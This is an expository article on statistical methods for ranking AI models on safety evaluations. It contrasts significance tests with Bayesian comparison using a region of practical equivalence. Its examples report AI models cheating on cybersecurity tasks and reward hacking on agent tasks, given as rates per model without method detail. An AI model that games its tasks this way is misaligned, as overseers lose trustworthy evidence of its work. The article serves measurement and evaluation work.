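# Bayesian Comparison with a Region of Practical Equivalence versus Significance Tests for Ranking AI Models on Safety Evaluations

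## What does it take to rank AI models on a safety evaluation?

A safety evaluation tests how an AI model behaves when it could do harm, such as whether it helps with a request about chemical weapons or cheats on a programming task when cheating is the easy way to finish. The evaluator gives several models the same tests, counts how often each one behaves unsafely, and ranks them by the result. It is hard to tell which gaps in the ranking reflect a difference between the models and which reflect luck, and the usual tool for this is the significance test. Since 2017 a group of researchers has argued that people who compare classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) should replace significance tests with the probability that one classifier is better than another, worse, or practically the same. Safety evaluations seem like a natural but difficult place to try this proposal, because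 the models are often nearly identical and the failures are few.

An *item* is one test prompt, task or scenario, and a *suite* is a set of items that test the same kind of unsafe behaviour. A model's *failure rate* is the share of items on which it behaves unsafely, so lower is better. *Variants* are closely related models, such as several fine-tunes of one base model (copies the developer has trained further in different ways) or several checkpoints (snapshots from one training run).

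Someone also has to decide what counts as a failure. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, counts a run of a cybersecurity task as cheating when the model goes outside the task's scope or breaks the rules. A second language model checks the full record of each run against this definition. It can miss cheating, so AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds.

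### Why a score is uncertain

A model's score will probably change if you run it again on the same prompts, because language models choose their words partly at random. The score will also change on a new set of prompts of the same kind, because the new prompts happen to be a little harder or easier. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US standards institute NIST, separates two quantities that a single score tends to blur. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is performance across the wider set of similar questions.

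A little algebra shows why the distinction matters. Suppose that a suite has *m* items and the evaluator runs the model *k* times on each. As an estimate of the failure rate across the wider universe, the score has variance

V(between)/*m* + V(within)/(*mk*),

where V(between) measures how much the risk of failure varies from item to item, and V(within) how erratic the model is on a single item. More runs shrink only the second term.

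A model that fails 20% of its runs on 25 scenarios, with five runs each, might fail every time on five scenarios and never on the other twenty. Extra runs of each scenario then add no information, and the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the score) is 8 percentage points, because the score varies only with which 25 scenarios the evaluator wrote. If every scenario instead carries the same 20% risk of failure, all 125 runs count as separate evidence and the standard error falls to 3.6 points.

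An evaluator who cares only about those 25 scenarios can ignore the first term. That is seldom enough for safety, because users will bring prompts that nobody tested. Including the term can change the result of a comparison. Among the 22 language models that NIST analysed, some pairs may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

The obvious remedy is to add more items, but this can be expensive. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) note in *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK institute, that a single task in some benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars in model output.

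### Comparing two models item by item

When two models answer the same items, comparing only their failure rates leaves out which items each one failed, and this can change the evidence for a difference between them. Suppose model A fails 20 of 200 items (10%) and model B fails 26 (13%). If B fails all of A's 20 items and six more, the models disagree on only those six, and A does better on every one. If their failures don't overlap at all, the models disagree on 46 items, which split almost evenly, with A doing better on 26 and B on 20.

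Items on which both models fail, or neither does, contribute nothing to the difference between the two rates. All of it comes from the *discordant items*, on which one model fails and the other does not. With *b* discordant items against one model and *c* against the other, out of *n*, the difference is (*b* − *c*)/*n* and its standard error is roughly

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*.

For the imaginary pair, this gives 1.2 points when the failures overlap completely and 3.4 points when they do not overlap. Ignoring the pairing gives 3.2 points in both cases.

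Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends reporting intervals on pairwise differences because comparing models on the same item cancels noise they share. Comparisons between variants of one base model should benefit more than most, since the variants tend to fail on the same prompts.

In a smaller case, closer to what a developer might face before a release, a current model and a new variant each answer the same 100 prompts.

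| | New variant fails | New variant behaves safely | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model fails | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Current model behaves safely | 4 | 93 | 97 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

On 100 prompts, the failure rate rose from 3% to 6%. The variant may be twice as dangerous, or the rise may be due to chance, since only five prompts changed outcome, four for the worse and one for the better. McNemar's test, the classic significance test for paired pass/fail results, uses only those five prompts, while a Bayesian analysis can also use the counts of prompts that both models passed or both failed.

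### The statistical terms

Suppose a model fails none of 30 items, and its developer wonders whether the true failure rate could still be as high as 10%.

A significance test starts from a *null hypothesis*. When researchers compare models, the null hypothesis is nearly always that the difference is exactly zero; here it is that the failure rate is exactly 10%. The *p-value* is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis were true. A model with a 10% failure rate would pass all 30 independent items with probability 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.042, which is the p-value. By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05.

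A *confidence interval* is a range produced by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, called its *coverage*. A 95% confidence interval for the failure rate here runs from 0 to 9.5%. The 95% describes how often the method would capture the true rate over many repetitions, not this particular range.

Bayesian inference begins with a *prior*, a probability distribution for the unknown quantity before the data come in. A prior that treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely gives a 10% probability that the rate is below 10%. The *posterior* is the same distribution updated with the data. After 30 items with no failures, it gives a 96% probability that the rate is below 10%. A *credible interval* contains a stated share of the posterior probability, and the 95% interval here runs from 0 to 9.2%. It is nearly the same as the confidence interval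 but has a different interpretation. Anyone who accepts the prior can say there is a 95% probability that the rate lies in that range.

The *region of practical equivalence*, or ROPE, is the range of differences judged too small to matter. If it runs from minus one to plus one percentage point, two models whose failure rates differ by 0.4 points count as practically the same, and two that differ by 3 points do not. Luettgau and colleagues illustrate the need for such a range with a developer who sets an alarm at 25% correct answers on a test of some worrying capability. A model at 24.9% passes as harmless and a model at 25.1% counts as risky, though hardly anyone believes the difference is worth acting on.

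### Three decisions that a ranking serves

People use the same list of failure rates to choose a model, to certify one and to publish a league table, but quite different mistakes are acceptable for each use.

A developer choosing among variants has to ship one of them. Arawjo describes a typical case of comparing eight models and five prompts on a 30-item test set while also considering cost. The AI security company Gray Swan sells such comparisons, and in *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* it offers developers scores across checkpoints and safeguard settings. The harm from a wrong choice is only the gap between the chosen variant and the best one. If two variants truly differ by 0.2 points, that harm is 0.2 points, and demanding proof before choosing would be a waste. If nothing else separates them, the developer might as well take the variant with the lower score.

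To certify that a release is no worse than the last one, the developer has to rule out that the new model is more dangerous by an amount that matters. Statisticians call this a *non-inferiority* claim, and it requires stating that amount as a margin. The claim is one-sided, so it still holds if the new model is much safer. Failing to find a difference between the models is very weak evidence for the claim, because a test with few items can easily miss a real difference.

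A full ranking places the greatest demands on the data, because readers may compare any two models on it. A list of 20 models contains 190 pairs. Some pairs will be too close to call, and an accurate ranking has to show them as ties. Arawjo's software sorts models into rank bands for this purpose. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter hopes that its public ranking will start a "race to the top" among AI companies. A ranking that orders tied models by chance would reward some of those companies for luck.

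### What evaluators publish now

Luettgau and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most evaluation reports gave only point estimates, with no measure of uncertainty, and called the prevailing habit the "highest-number-is-best approach". Arawjo cites a review by Bean and colleagues (2025) in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics. The review covered AI benchmarks in general, so the share among safety evaluations could be higher or lower.

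Raw counts let readers estimate the uncertainty in each model's rate. In July 2026 AISI published cheating rates for five models on cybersecurity tasks, and *最新安全评估报告：GPT、Claude五款模型集体作弊，GPT-5.4比例最高* (茄子, 2026) gives the counts for the three highest. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 60 (12.6%) and GPT-5.5 in 54 (11.4%). Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview followed at 9.1% and 7.8%. If the runs were independent, the rate for GPT-5.4 has a standard error of about 1.6 points, which is slightly more than the gap between it and GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers can't do the paired comparison from these totals, because they don't show how often the models cheated on the same tasks.

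The most prominent recent ranking is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the company launched in December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, meaning that an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, and 20 models have one. These are nine of them:

| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
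| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The exact number of runs behind each rate is unclear. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the 25 scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each version of a scenario five times. One version per scenario would make 125 runs. But 125 equally weighted runs cannot produce a rate of 4.1%, since five failures make 4.0% and six make 4.8%. So some scenarios must have several versions, or the weights must be unequal.

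Gray Swan calculates intervals, but its overview page lists the rates without them. According to Faisal, who calls the intervals wide, the one for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. If that is a 95% interval, about 140 independent runs would give one equally wide. The real number of runs may well be larger, because five attempts at the same scenario tend to have similar results and so provide less information than five attempts at different scenarios.

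The broad ranking is sound, since luck could not plausibly put Gemini 3.8 Flash level with GPT-6.2 Astra, but the order of models with similar rates is less certain. Astra and Sol are 0.3 points apart, or three runs in a thousand, and the published rates alone give little reason to expect the same order on a new set of scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon are harder to judge. Neon's rate falls just above the interval for Opus 5.5, but Neon's rate is uncertain too, and comparing error bars by eye does not settle which model is better. A paired analysis might, since every model faced the same 25 scenarios. Faisal reports that Gray Swan publishes free data for each model and environment, which would let an outsider match the two models across 11 environments.

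## Which significance tests are used, and what are they accused of?

In the running example, the five discordant items split four to one against the new variant. If the two models had the same failure rate, each discordant item would be equally likely to count against either model, like a fair coin toss. McNemar's test therefore calculates how likely five fair tosses are to split at least as unevenly as four to one.

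With *b* discordant items against one model and *c* against the other, the exact two-sided p-value is

*p* = 2 × [C(*b* + *c*, 0) + … + C(*b* + *c*, min(*b*, *c*))] / 2ᵇ⁺ᶜ,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* items from *n*. Five tosses have 32 equally likely sequences, of which one has no heads and five have exactly one, so *p* = 2 × 6/32 = 0.375. The evaluator cannot reject the hypothesis that the two models are equally safe. No split of five items would have been enough, since even five to nothing gives 0.0625. The exact test needs at least six discordant items, all against the same model.

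Because the count moves in whole steps, the exact test rejects a true null hypothesis less often than its 5% threshold allows. The *mid-p* version corrects for this by subtracting the probability of the observed split, here 5/32, from the exact *p*-value, which gives *p* = 0.22. A large-sample version computes *z* = (*b* − *c*)/√(*b* + *c*) = 1.34 and gives *p* = 0.18. All three versions lead to the same decision in this example. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared them in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no true difference. At the 5% level, the exact test wrongly rejected the null hypothesis 2.0% of the time on average and the mid-p test 3.5%. The mid-p test's error rate never exceeded 5%, while the large-sample test's did in 29% of scenarios, though only slightly. Fagerland and colleagues advise against ever reporting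 the exact test.

### Putting an interval around the difference

The p-value leaves out how large the difference might be. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends that evaluators publish the difference itself with a paired standard error, a general version of the earlier formula for discordant items. The evaluator subtracts one model's score from the other's on each of the *n* items to get differences *d*ᵢ with mean *d̄*, and computes

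SE = √( Σ(*d*ᵢ − *d̄*)² / (*n*(*n* − 1)) ).

In the running example, four of the differences are 1, one is −1 and the other 95 are zero. The mean is 3 percentage points and the standard error is 2.2, so the 95% interval (the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) runs from −1.4 to +7.4 points. The normal approximation behind this interval is rough with only five discordant items. Still, the interval is more useful than *p* = 0.375 because it shows that the new variant could be slightly safer than the current model or could fail about seven more prompts in every hundred.

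This method also works when the evaluator runs each item several times and averages the results, whereas McNemar's test needs a single pass or fail per item. In Miller's worked example with 198 questions, averaging ten runs per question instead of using one lowers the smallest difference that the evaluator can detect 80% of the time from 13.2 points to 7.5. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, reports similar gains on real models. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, a typical pair of models had to differ by 11 points to reach *p* < 0.05 without pairing or averaging, but only by 2 to 4 points with both.

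Both methods assume that the items are independent, but ten versions of one scenario would not be. Miller gives a clustered standard error that accounts for correlation between items in the same group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the one that assumes independence.

### Classifiers trained on overlapping data

The researchers who proposed the Bayesian alternative worked mostly with classifiers, and their problem was harder because they wanted to compare learning methods as well as finished models. To compare how well two methods learn from a data set, a researcher trains both on part of the data and tests them on the rest. Data are usually scarce, so the researcher reuses them. In *ten-fold cross-validation*, the researcher splits the data into ten parts and tests the methods on each part in turn, after training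 them on the other nine. Repeating this ten times with different splits yields 100 differences in accuracy.

Those 100 numbers carry much less information than 100 independent ones. Within one repetition, any two training sets share eight-ninths of their cases, so a quirk of the data that favours one method will favour it in nearly every fold. An ordinary t-test, which divides the mean difference by σ̂/√*n* (σ̂ being the standard deviation of the differences), ignores this and finds significant differences far too often. Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, added a term to the denominator:

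*t* = *d̄* / √( σ̂² (1/*n* + *n*(test)/*n*(train)) ).

In ten-fold cross-validation the new term is 1/9, which keeps the standard error from falling below a third of σ̂. Without the term, a researcher could shrink the standard error towards zero by repeating the procedure on the same data. The correction is a rule of thumb, because Nadeau and Bengio also proved that nobody can estimate the correlation between folds without bias.

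The correction makes a big difference. *Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2016) compared two simple classifiers, naive Bayes and a refinement of it called AODE, on the *anneal* data set. The mean difference was 1.94 points, with a standard deviation of 1.58. The ordinary formula would give a *t* of about 12, while the corrected one gives 3.5 and a p-value of 0.0007.

A safety evaluation normally tests finished models, with no retraining between items, so it does not need this correction. But a developer who compares two fine-tuning recipes by applying each to overlapping samples of training data would have the same problem as the classifier researchers.

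### Several data sets or suites

Averaging failure rates across suites can mislead, because a two-point rise in help with chemical weapons hardly means the same as a two-point rise in rude replies. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) raised this problem for classifiers and recommended tests based on ranks. These tests count each data set, or suite, as one observation, however many items it contains.

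For two models he recommended the *Wilcoxon signed-rank test*. The evaluator takes the difference between the models on each of *N* suites, ranks these differences by size while ignoring their sign, and adds up the ranks separately for the suites that each model wins. If the models are equally good, both sums should be near *N*(*N* + 1)/4. The test looks at the smaller sum, *T*, and for large *N* uses

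*z* = (*T* − *N*(*N* + 1)/4) / √( *N*(*N* + 1)(2*N* + 1)/24 ).

Demšar applied the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to a decision-tree program, C4.5, with and without tuning of one setting, on 14 data sets. The rank sums were 93 in favor of tuning and 12 against. With 14 data sets, a smaller sum of 21 or less is significant at the 5% level, so tuning helped. This test also works poorly on small collections of suites. With five suites, even a model that wins on every one gets *p* = 2/32 = 0.0625, which is not significant at the 5% level.

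Demšar warns against counting only the suites on which one model is significantly better. He imagines an algorithm that beats another on all of 1,000 data sets, but never significantly. Although any one of those wins could be luck, luck could not explain all of them.

When there are more than two models, the *Friedman test* ranks all *k* of them on each suite, averages each model's ranks to get *R*ⱼ, and checks whether the averages differ by more than chance would explain:

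χ² = 12*N*/(*k*(*k* + 1)) × [ Σ*R*ⱼ² − *k*(*k* + 1)²/4 ].

A significant result means only that some of the models differ. To find out which, the evaluator follows up with a *post-hoc* comparison of pairs. In the Nemenyi version, two models differ significantly if their average ranks are at least

CD = *q* √( *k*(*k* + 1)/(6*N*) )

apart, where *q* grows with the number of models to allow for the many pairs.

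The Friedman test can find a significant difference even when the follow-up test finds none between any pair. Demšar ranked four versions of C4.5 on the same 14 data sets and got average ranks of 1.96, 2.00, 2.89 and 3.14. The Friedman test found a significant difference, but the critical difference was 1.25 and the best and worst versions were only 1.18 apart, so no pair passed. When he compared the other versions only with the untuned original, the critical difference fell to 1.16 and the best version passed. A developer who wants to know whether any variant improves on the current release should likewise compare the variants only with that release. A full league table requires much larger gaps because it compares so many pairs. With 20 models and 17 suites, two models would have to be about seven places apart on average to pass.

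### How extra variants can change a verdict

A model's rank depends on the other models in the list, so adding model C can change the test result for models A and B. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) explains how this can happen, and one of its cases applies directly to a safety leaderboard.

Suppose models A and B come from rival developers and are tested on 20 suites. A is safer on ten and B on the other ten. A sign test, which counts wins, gives *p* = 1, the strongest possible result in favour of no difference. A's developer then adds three variants of A to the comparison. Each is slightly worse than the one before on every suite, but all three are still ahead of B wherever A is.

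| | Rank on the 10 suites B wins | Rank on the 10 suites A wins | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| A, variant 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| A, variant 2 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| A, variant 3 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 3.0 |

With five models and 20 suites, the critical difference is 1.36. The average ranks of A and B are now 1.5 apart, so A counts as significantly safer than B, although neither model's results have changed. A's variants move B from second place to fifth on the suites A wins, but they don't change A's rank on the suites B wins because they all finish behind A.

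Extra models can also hide a real difference. In a simulation with 20 data sets, Benavoli and colleagues compared two algorithms that truly differed. The sign test detected the difference 94% of the time, but the mean-rank test detected it only 4.6% of the time when the comparison included three much stronger algorithms. With real classifiers, the result also depended on which others were included. On 54 data sets, naive Bayes differed significantly from a version called hidden naive Bayes for only seven of the ten possible pairs of additional classifiers.

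The remedy is to test each pair separately, for example with the Wilcoxon test, and adjust the significance threshold for the number of pairs. The Wilcoxon test gives *p* = 0.0002 for the two versions of naive Bayes, regardless of which other algorithms are compared. This flaw is a good reason to avoid average ranks on a leaderboard with many variants, but not to give up significance tests.

### The case against significance tests

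*Time for a Change* goes much further and argues that machine-learning researchers should abandon significance tests. Benavoli and colleagues' first objection is that researchers want to know how probable it is that one model is better than another, but the p-value is calculated by assuming the models are equal. People often mistake the p-value for the probability they want. In the running example, this would mean reading the p-value of 0.375 as a 37.5% chance that the new variant is no more dangerous than the old one.

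The description is correct, but a defender can reply that the p-value offers a useful guarantee that requires no prior. A team that reports a change whenever *p* is below 0.05 will do so in at most about 5% of the comparisons in which nothing has changed. A developer and a regulator with very different expectations of a model can both accept that guarantee. The two approaches can also produce the same numbers. Benavoli and colleagues show that, under one particular flat prior, the posterior for cross-validated classifiers is the same curve that the corrected t-test uses. For anyone who accepts that prior, half the two-sided p-value is the posterior probability that the apparent winner is really the worse classifier, which is about 0.0003 for *anneal*.

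Another objection is that the null hypothesis of zero difference is false before anyone collects data, because two different classifiers almost never have exactly the same accuracy, so rejecting it is no discovery. This seems right for variants of a language model too, since almost any further training will change the failure rate at least slightly. But the test can still help show which model is safer. If the true difference is tiny but not zero, a two-sided test at the 5% level will identify the wrong model as safer at most about 2.5% of the time. A one-sided test avoids the objection, because its null hypothesis, that the new model is no worse, may well be true.

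If the null hypothesis is always false, enough data will always make the difference significant, however trivial it is. Benavoli and colleagues illustrate this by comparing two classifiers, naive Bayes and AODE, on a hepatitis data set. The difference is not significant with 15 of the 100 cross-validation results (*p* = 0.077) but becomes significant with all 100 (*p* = 0.048), although the differences in accuracy all lie within one percentage point of zero.

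The example is weaker than it looks, because the Nadeau-Bengio correction limits how far repetition can lower the p-value. The extra 85 results come from the same patients, split up in new ways. They took the p-value below 0.05, but even endless repetition beyond 100 results would shrink the standard error by only another 4%.

Language-model leaderboards provide a better example. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) calculated how many questions a benchmark would need for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the size observed. Two models ranked next to each other on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning test, were 0.91 points apart. Detecting that gap would require about 4,600 questions, and the test has 12,032. The required number is fairly low because the two models mostly succeeded and failed on the same questions. Variants of one base model should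 overlap at least as much, so trivial gaps between them will become significant with fewer questions than gaps of the same size between unrelated models.

Frequentists usually answer by reporting the confidence interval. For those two neighbours it runs from roughly 0.5 to 1.3 points, which shows that the gap is real but small. Reporting intervals also answers the complaint that p-values hide uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues point to two data sets, both with *p* near 0.001, where the differences in accuracy were spread over 35 points on one and 7 on the other. Publishing intervals for both would make the contrast obvious.

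The objection hardest to answer from within significance testing is that a test that fails to reject the null hypothesis gives no conclusion. Two p-values can be almost the same even when the evidence for practical equivalence is very different. On a data set called *audiology*, *p* was 0.622 and nearly all the differences were smaller than one point, so the two classifiers were probably equivalent for practical purposes. On a breast cancer data set, *p* was 0.598, but the differences were much more spread out and equivalence was far less certain.

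Careful frequentists do not treat a non-significant result as evidence that two models are equivalent. When a test could not place one version of C4.5 in either the better or the worse group, Demšar wrote that the data were "not sufficient to reach any conclusion". A confidence interval around zero supports equivalence only if it is narrow. Frequentists also have equivalence tests, which can support the conclusion that a difference lies within a stated margin.

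Benavoli and colleagues also call the 5% threshold arbitrary. Kotawala found an example on HellaSwag, a common-sense test with 10,042 questions, where Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B were 0.46 points apart. The large-sample McNemar test gives *p* = 0.049 and the exact test gives 0.054, so the choice of formula determines whether the gap is significant. Researchers can avoid this problem by publishing the p-value and the interval without a verdict. If they need a verdict, they can set the threshold according to how serious each kind of mistake would be.

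The conventional significance threshold implies a view of how bad a false claim of a difference is relative to a missed one. Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Hypothesis Testing in Machine Learning*, compared the signed-rank test with a Bayesian counterpart that minimises expected loss. The two made the same decisions only when a false claim was treated as 19 times as bad as a missed difference. This caution may be sensible when comparing algorithms, since it keeps spurious improvements out of the literature. In a safety evaluation, however, a false claim means an unnecessary alarm about a harmless update, while a missed difference means a more dangerous model reaches users. A safety team is unlikely to knowingly treat the unnecessary alarm as 19 times worse.

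Benavoli and colleagues add that a p-value depends on when the researcher planned to stop collecting data, which matters most when an evaluator keeps adding items until a significant result appears.

### Which objections matter when data are scarce

The worry about too much data rarely applies to a safety suite with 100 or 200 items. Even large capability benchmarks often have too few items. Kotawala found that in 11 of 40 comparisons of open models on four benchmarks, the benchmark was too small to reliably detect a gap of the observed size. Those 11 included all seven comparisons with a gap of two points or less.

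Miller gives a formula for the number of items needed. For a 5% test with an 80% chance of success it amounts to

*n* ≈ 7.85 × Var(*d*)/δ²,

where δ is the difference to detect and Var(*d*) the variance of the item-by-item differences. If models disagree on 5% of items, as in the running example, the developer needs about 430 items to detect a three-point difference and about 3,900 to detect a one-point difference.

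With only 100 items, a McNemar test would usually fail to reject the null hypothesis even if the new variant failed twice as often as the current model, 6% against 3%. If discordant items were as common as in the running example, the exact test would detect this rise in only about one experiment in ten, and the mid-p test in 18% of experiments.

The rare significant results can also exaggerate the gap between models. On 100 items, the exact test cannot reach significance unless the observed gap is at least 6 points, because the smallest significant split is six to zero. If the true gap is 3 points, every significant result will overstate it by a factor of two or more. An interval would show how uncertain the estimate is, but an evaluator who publishes only the significant gaps will still publish exaggerated ones.

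The objection about non-rejection matters most when a developer treats "no significant difference" as permission to release. Under that rule the burden of proof falls on whoever suspects harm, and a model is more likely to pass if the developer tests it on fewer prompts. A developer who cut the suite from 100 prompts to 50 would be even less likely to detect a doubling of the failure rate, and one who used only five could never find a significant difference with the exact test.

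## How does the Bayesian comparison of classifiers work?

A developer who finds "no significant difference" on 100 prompts has learned very little. Benavoli and colleagues instead propose calculating three probabilities for each comparison: that the first classifier is better by an amount that matters, that the second one is, and that the difference lies inside the region of practical equivalence (ROPE). For classifiers, they set the ROPE at −1 to +1 percentage points of difference in accuracy. To calculate the probabilities, they describe the Bayesian correlated t-test for a single data set, and the Bayesian signed-rank test and a hierarchical model for multiple data sets.

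### One data set: the Bayesian correlated t-test

The Bayesian correlated t-test models each of the 100 cross-validation differences as the true mean difference μ plus normally distributed noise, and assumes that every pair of noise terms has the same correlation ρ. The data can't be used to estimate ρ, because its maximum-likelihood estimate is zero whatever the results are. Benavoli and colleagues therefore use Nadeau and Bengio's rule of thumb and set ρ to the share of the data in each test fold, which is 1/10.

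The prior covers both μ and the size of the noise. With the flat prior, the posterior for μ is a Student distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal. Its centre is the observed mean difference and its scale is the standard error from the corrected t-test. The three probabilities are the areas under this curve to the left of the ROPE, inside it and to its right.

On the *anneal* data set, AODE beat naive Bayes by a mean of 1.94 points, and the posterior distribution has a scale of 0.55 points. The edge of the ROPE, at one point, is 1.7 scale units below the mean, so the probability that AODE is better by more than a point is about 95.4%. Nearly all of the remaining 4.6% lies inside the ROPE. The p-value for the same data was 0.0007. AODE is almost certainly better on this data set, but the evidence that it is better by enough to matter is only moderately strong.

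On another data set, *squash-unstored*, AODE was 5.6 points ahead of naive Bayes, but the results varied so much that the p-value was 0.30. The Bayesian test gives a 79% probability that AODE is practically better, 13% that naive Bayes is, and 9% that they are equivalent. This is too uncertain to publish as a discovery, but it gives someone who must choose between the two a reason to pick AODE.

The same calculation applies to two finished language models if ρ is set to zero, since no training data overlap. In the running example, the new variant failed 3 points more often than the current model, with a standard error of 2.2 points. With a ROPE of one point either way, the probability is 81% that the variant is practically worse, 15% that the two are equivalent and 4% that the variant is practically better. These figures are rough because they come from only five discordant items.

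The method can also give far too much certainty. If two classifiers score the same in every fold, the standard error is zero and the entire posterior is concentrated at a difference of zero, so the probability of equivalence is 100% however small the data set. This probably happened on two data sets, *hayes-roth* and *labor*, where naive Bayes and AODE had a mean difference of 0.000 and a p-value of 1.000. Benavoli and colleagues count both as clear cases of equivalence. In a safety evaluation, two variants that passed the same ten prompts would also get a 100% probability of equivalence.

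### From three probabilities to a verdict

Benavoli and colleagues prefer that researchers look at the whole posterior, but they accept that people who run hundreds of comparisons need an automatic rule. Under their rule, researchers declare one classifier better, or the two equivalent, when the probability of that outcome exceeds 95%, and otherwise give no verdict.

They derive the 95% from a table of losses, which states how bad each combination of verdict and truth would be.

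| Verdict | A is practically better | A and B are equivalent | B is practically better |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Equivalent | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| B is better | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| No verdict | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The expected loss from declaring an outcome with probability *p* is 20(1 − *p*), while the loss from giving no verdict is always 1. Declaring the outcome therefore has the lower expected loss when 20(1 − *p*) is less than 1, which means *p* is above 0.95.

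This makes the threshold less arbitrary than the 5% of a significance test, because anyone who disagrees with it can change the losses. But the losses of 20 and 1 are also a convention, chosen to give the familiar 95%. Every wrong verdict also has the same loss, although a safety team would usually fear a missed danger more than a false alarm. If the loss for a false alarm were only 5, the team should raise the alarm at any probability above 80%, so the 81% in the running example would be enough. If the loss for a false declaration of equivalence were 100, the team would need a probability of 99% before declaring equivalence.

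A developer who has to ship one of two variants cannot use the bottom row, "no verdict". If the other losses are unchanged, the best choice is the most probable outcome.

### The test on 540 comparisons

Benavoli and colleagues compared five classifiers on 54 data sets to see how often the two approaches differ. Three were plain naive Bayes and two variants of it, AODE and hidden naive Bayes. The other two were decision trees: J48, an implementation of C4.5, and J48gr, which grafts extra branches onto a finished J48 tree. They applied both the corrected t-test and its Bayesian counterpart to each of the ten pairs of classifiers on every data set, for a total of 540 comparisons.

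| | Practically different | Practically equivalent | No verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant (*p* < 0.05) | 142 | 6 | 51 | 199 |
| Not significant | 0 | 74 | 267 | 341 |
| Total | 142 | 80 | 318 | 540 |

Of the 341 comparisons in which the t-test was inconclusive, the Bayesian test found the classifiers equivalent in 74, or 22%. Of the 199 differences that the t-test found significant, the Bayesian test confirmed 142 as large enough to matter and left 51 undecided. In the other six, it found the classifiers equivalent. One of these six comparisons was on the hepatitis data set, where the difference was tiny.

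Benavoli and colleagues report that the Bayesian test reached 222 verdicts and the t-test 199. That lead comes entirely from two decision trees, J48 and J48gr, which are so similar that they account for 42 of the 80 declared equivalences. Without that pair, the Bayesian test reaches 179 verdicts and the t-test 195, and the Bayesian test declares equivalence for only 12% of the non-significant results.

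In safety evaluations, the method is useful when models resemble each other as closely as the two trees do, as variants of one base model may. For models that differ more, it will mostly return no verdict, as it did in 59% of all the comparisons in this study. The study also cannot show which test was right more often, because nobody knows the true differences on real data sets.

### Many data sets: the Bayesian signed-rank test

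The Wilcoxon signed-rank test assumes that the differences between two classifiers follow a symmetric distribution. *A Bayesian Wilcoxon signed-rank test based on the Dirichlet process* (Benavoli, Mangili and colleagues, 2014) presents a Bayesian version without that assumption.

A *Dirichlet process* is a prior over probability distributions, used when the analyst doesn't want to assume a particular shape. In this test, the analyst takes the mean differences on the *q* data sets, *z*₁ to *z*_q_, and adds one invented observation, *z*₀. The analyst treats these values as the only possible ones and their frequencies as unknown. Each draw from the posterior gives the values random weights, *w*₀ to *w*_q_, that add up to one. Each real data set counts as one observation and the invented one counts as *s*. Benavoli and colleagues set *z*₀ to zero and *s* to one half.

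For each set of weights, the analyst calculates three shares. With a ROPE from −*r* to *r*, the share on the right is

θ(right) = Σᵢ Σⱼ *w*ᵢ*w*ⱼ × [*z*ᵢ + *z*ⱼ > 2*r*],

where the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. In other words, pick two data sets at random and average their differences. θ(right) is how often the average lies to the right of the ROPE.

Suppose a new variant's failure rate minus the current model's is 4, 2, 0.5 and −0.5 points on four suites, and one draw gives the suites equal weights and the invented observation zero weight. There are 16 ways to pick two suites, counting order and allowing the same suite twice. The average difference is above one point for ten of these pairs, inside the ROPE for six and below it for none. "Worse" has the largest share, so this draw counts as one vote for "worse".

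The analyst repeats this many times with new random weights and reports each outcome's share of the votes as its probability. Benavoli and colleagues used 150,000 draws to calculate a 90% probability that AODE is practically better than naive Bayes and a 10% probability that the two are equivalent.

Moving the invented observation as far as possible to either side made little difference to this result, which stayed between 89% and 90%. But with 54 data sets, that observation has less than 1% of the total weight on average. With five safety suites it would have 9%, which could be enough to affect the result noticeably.

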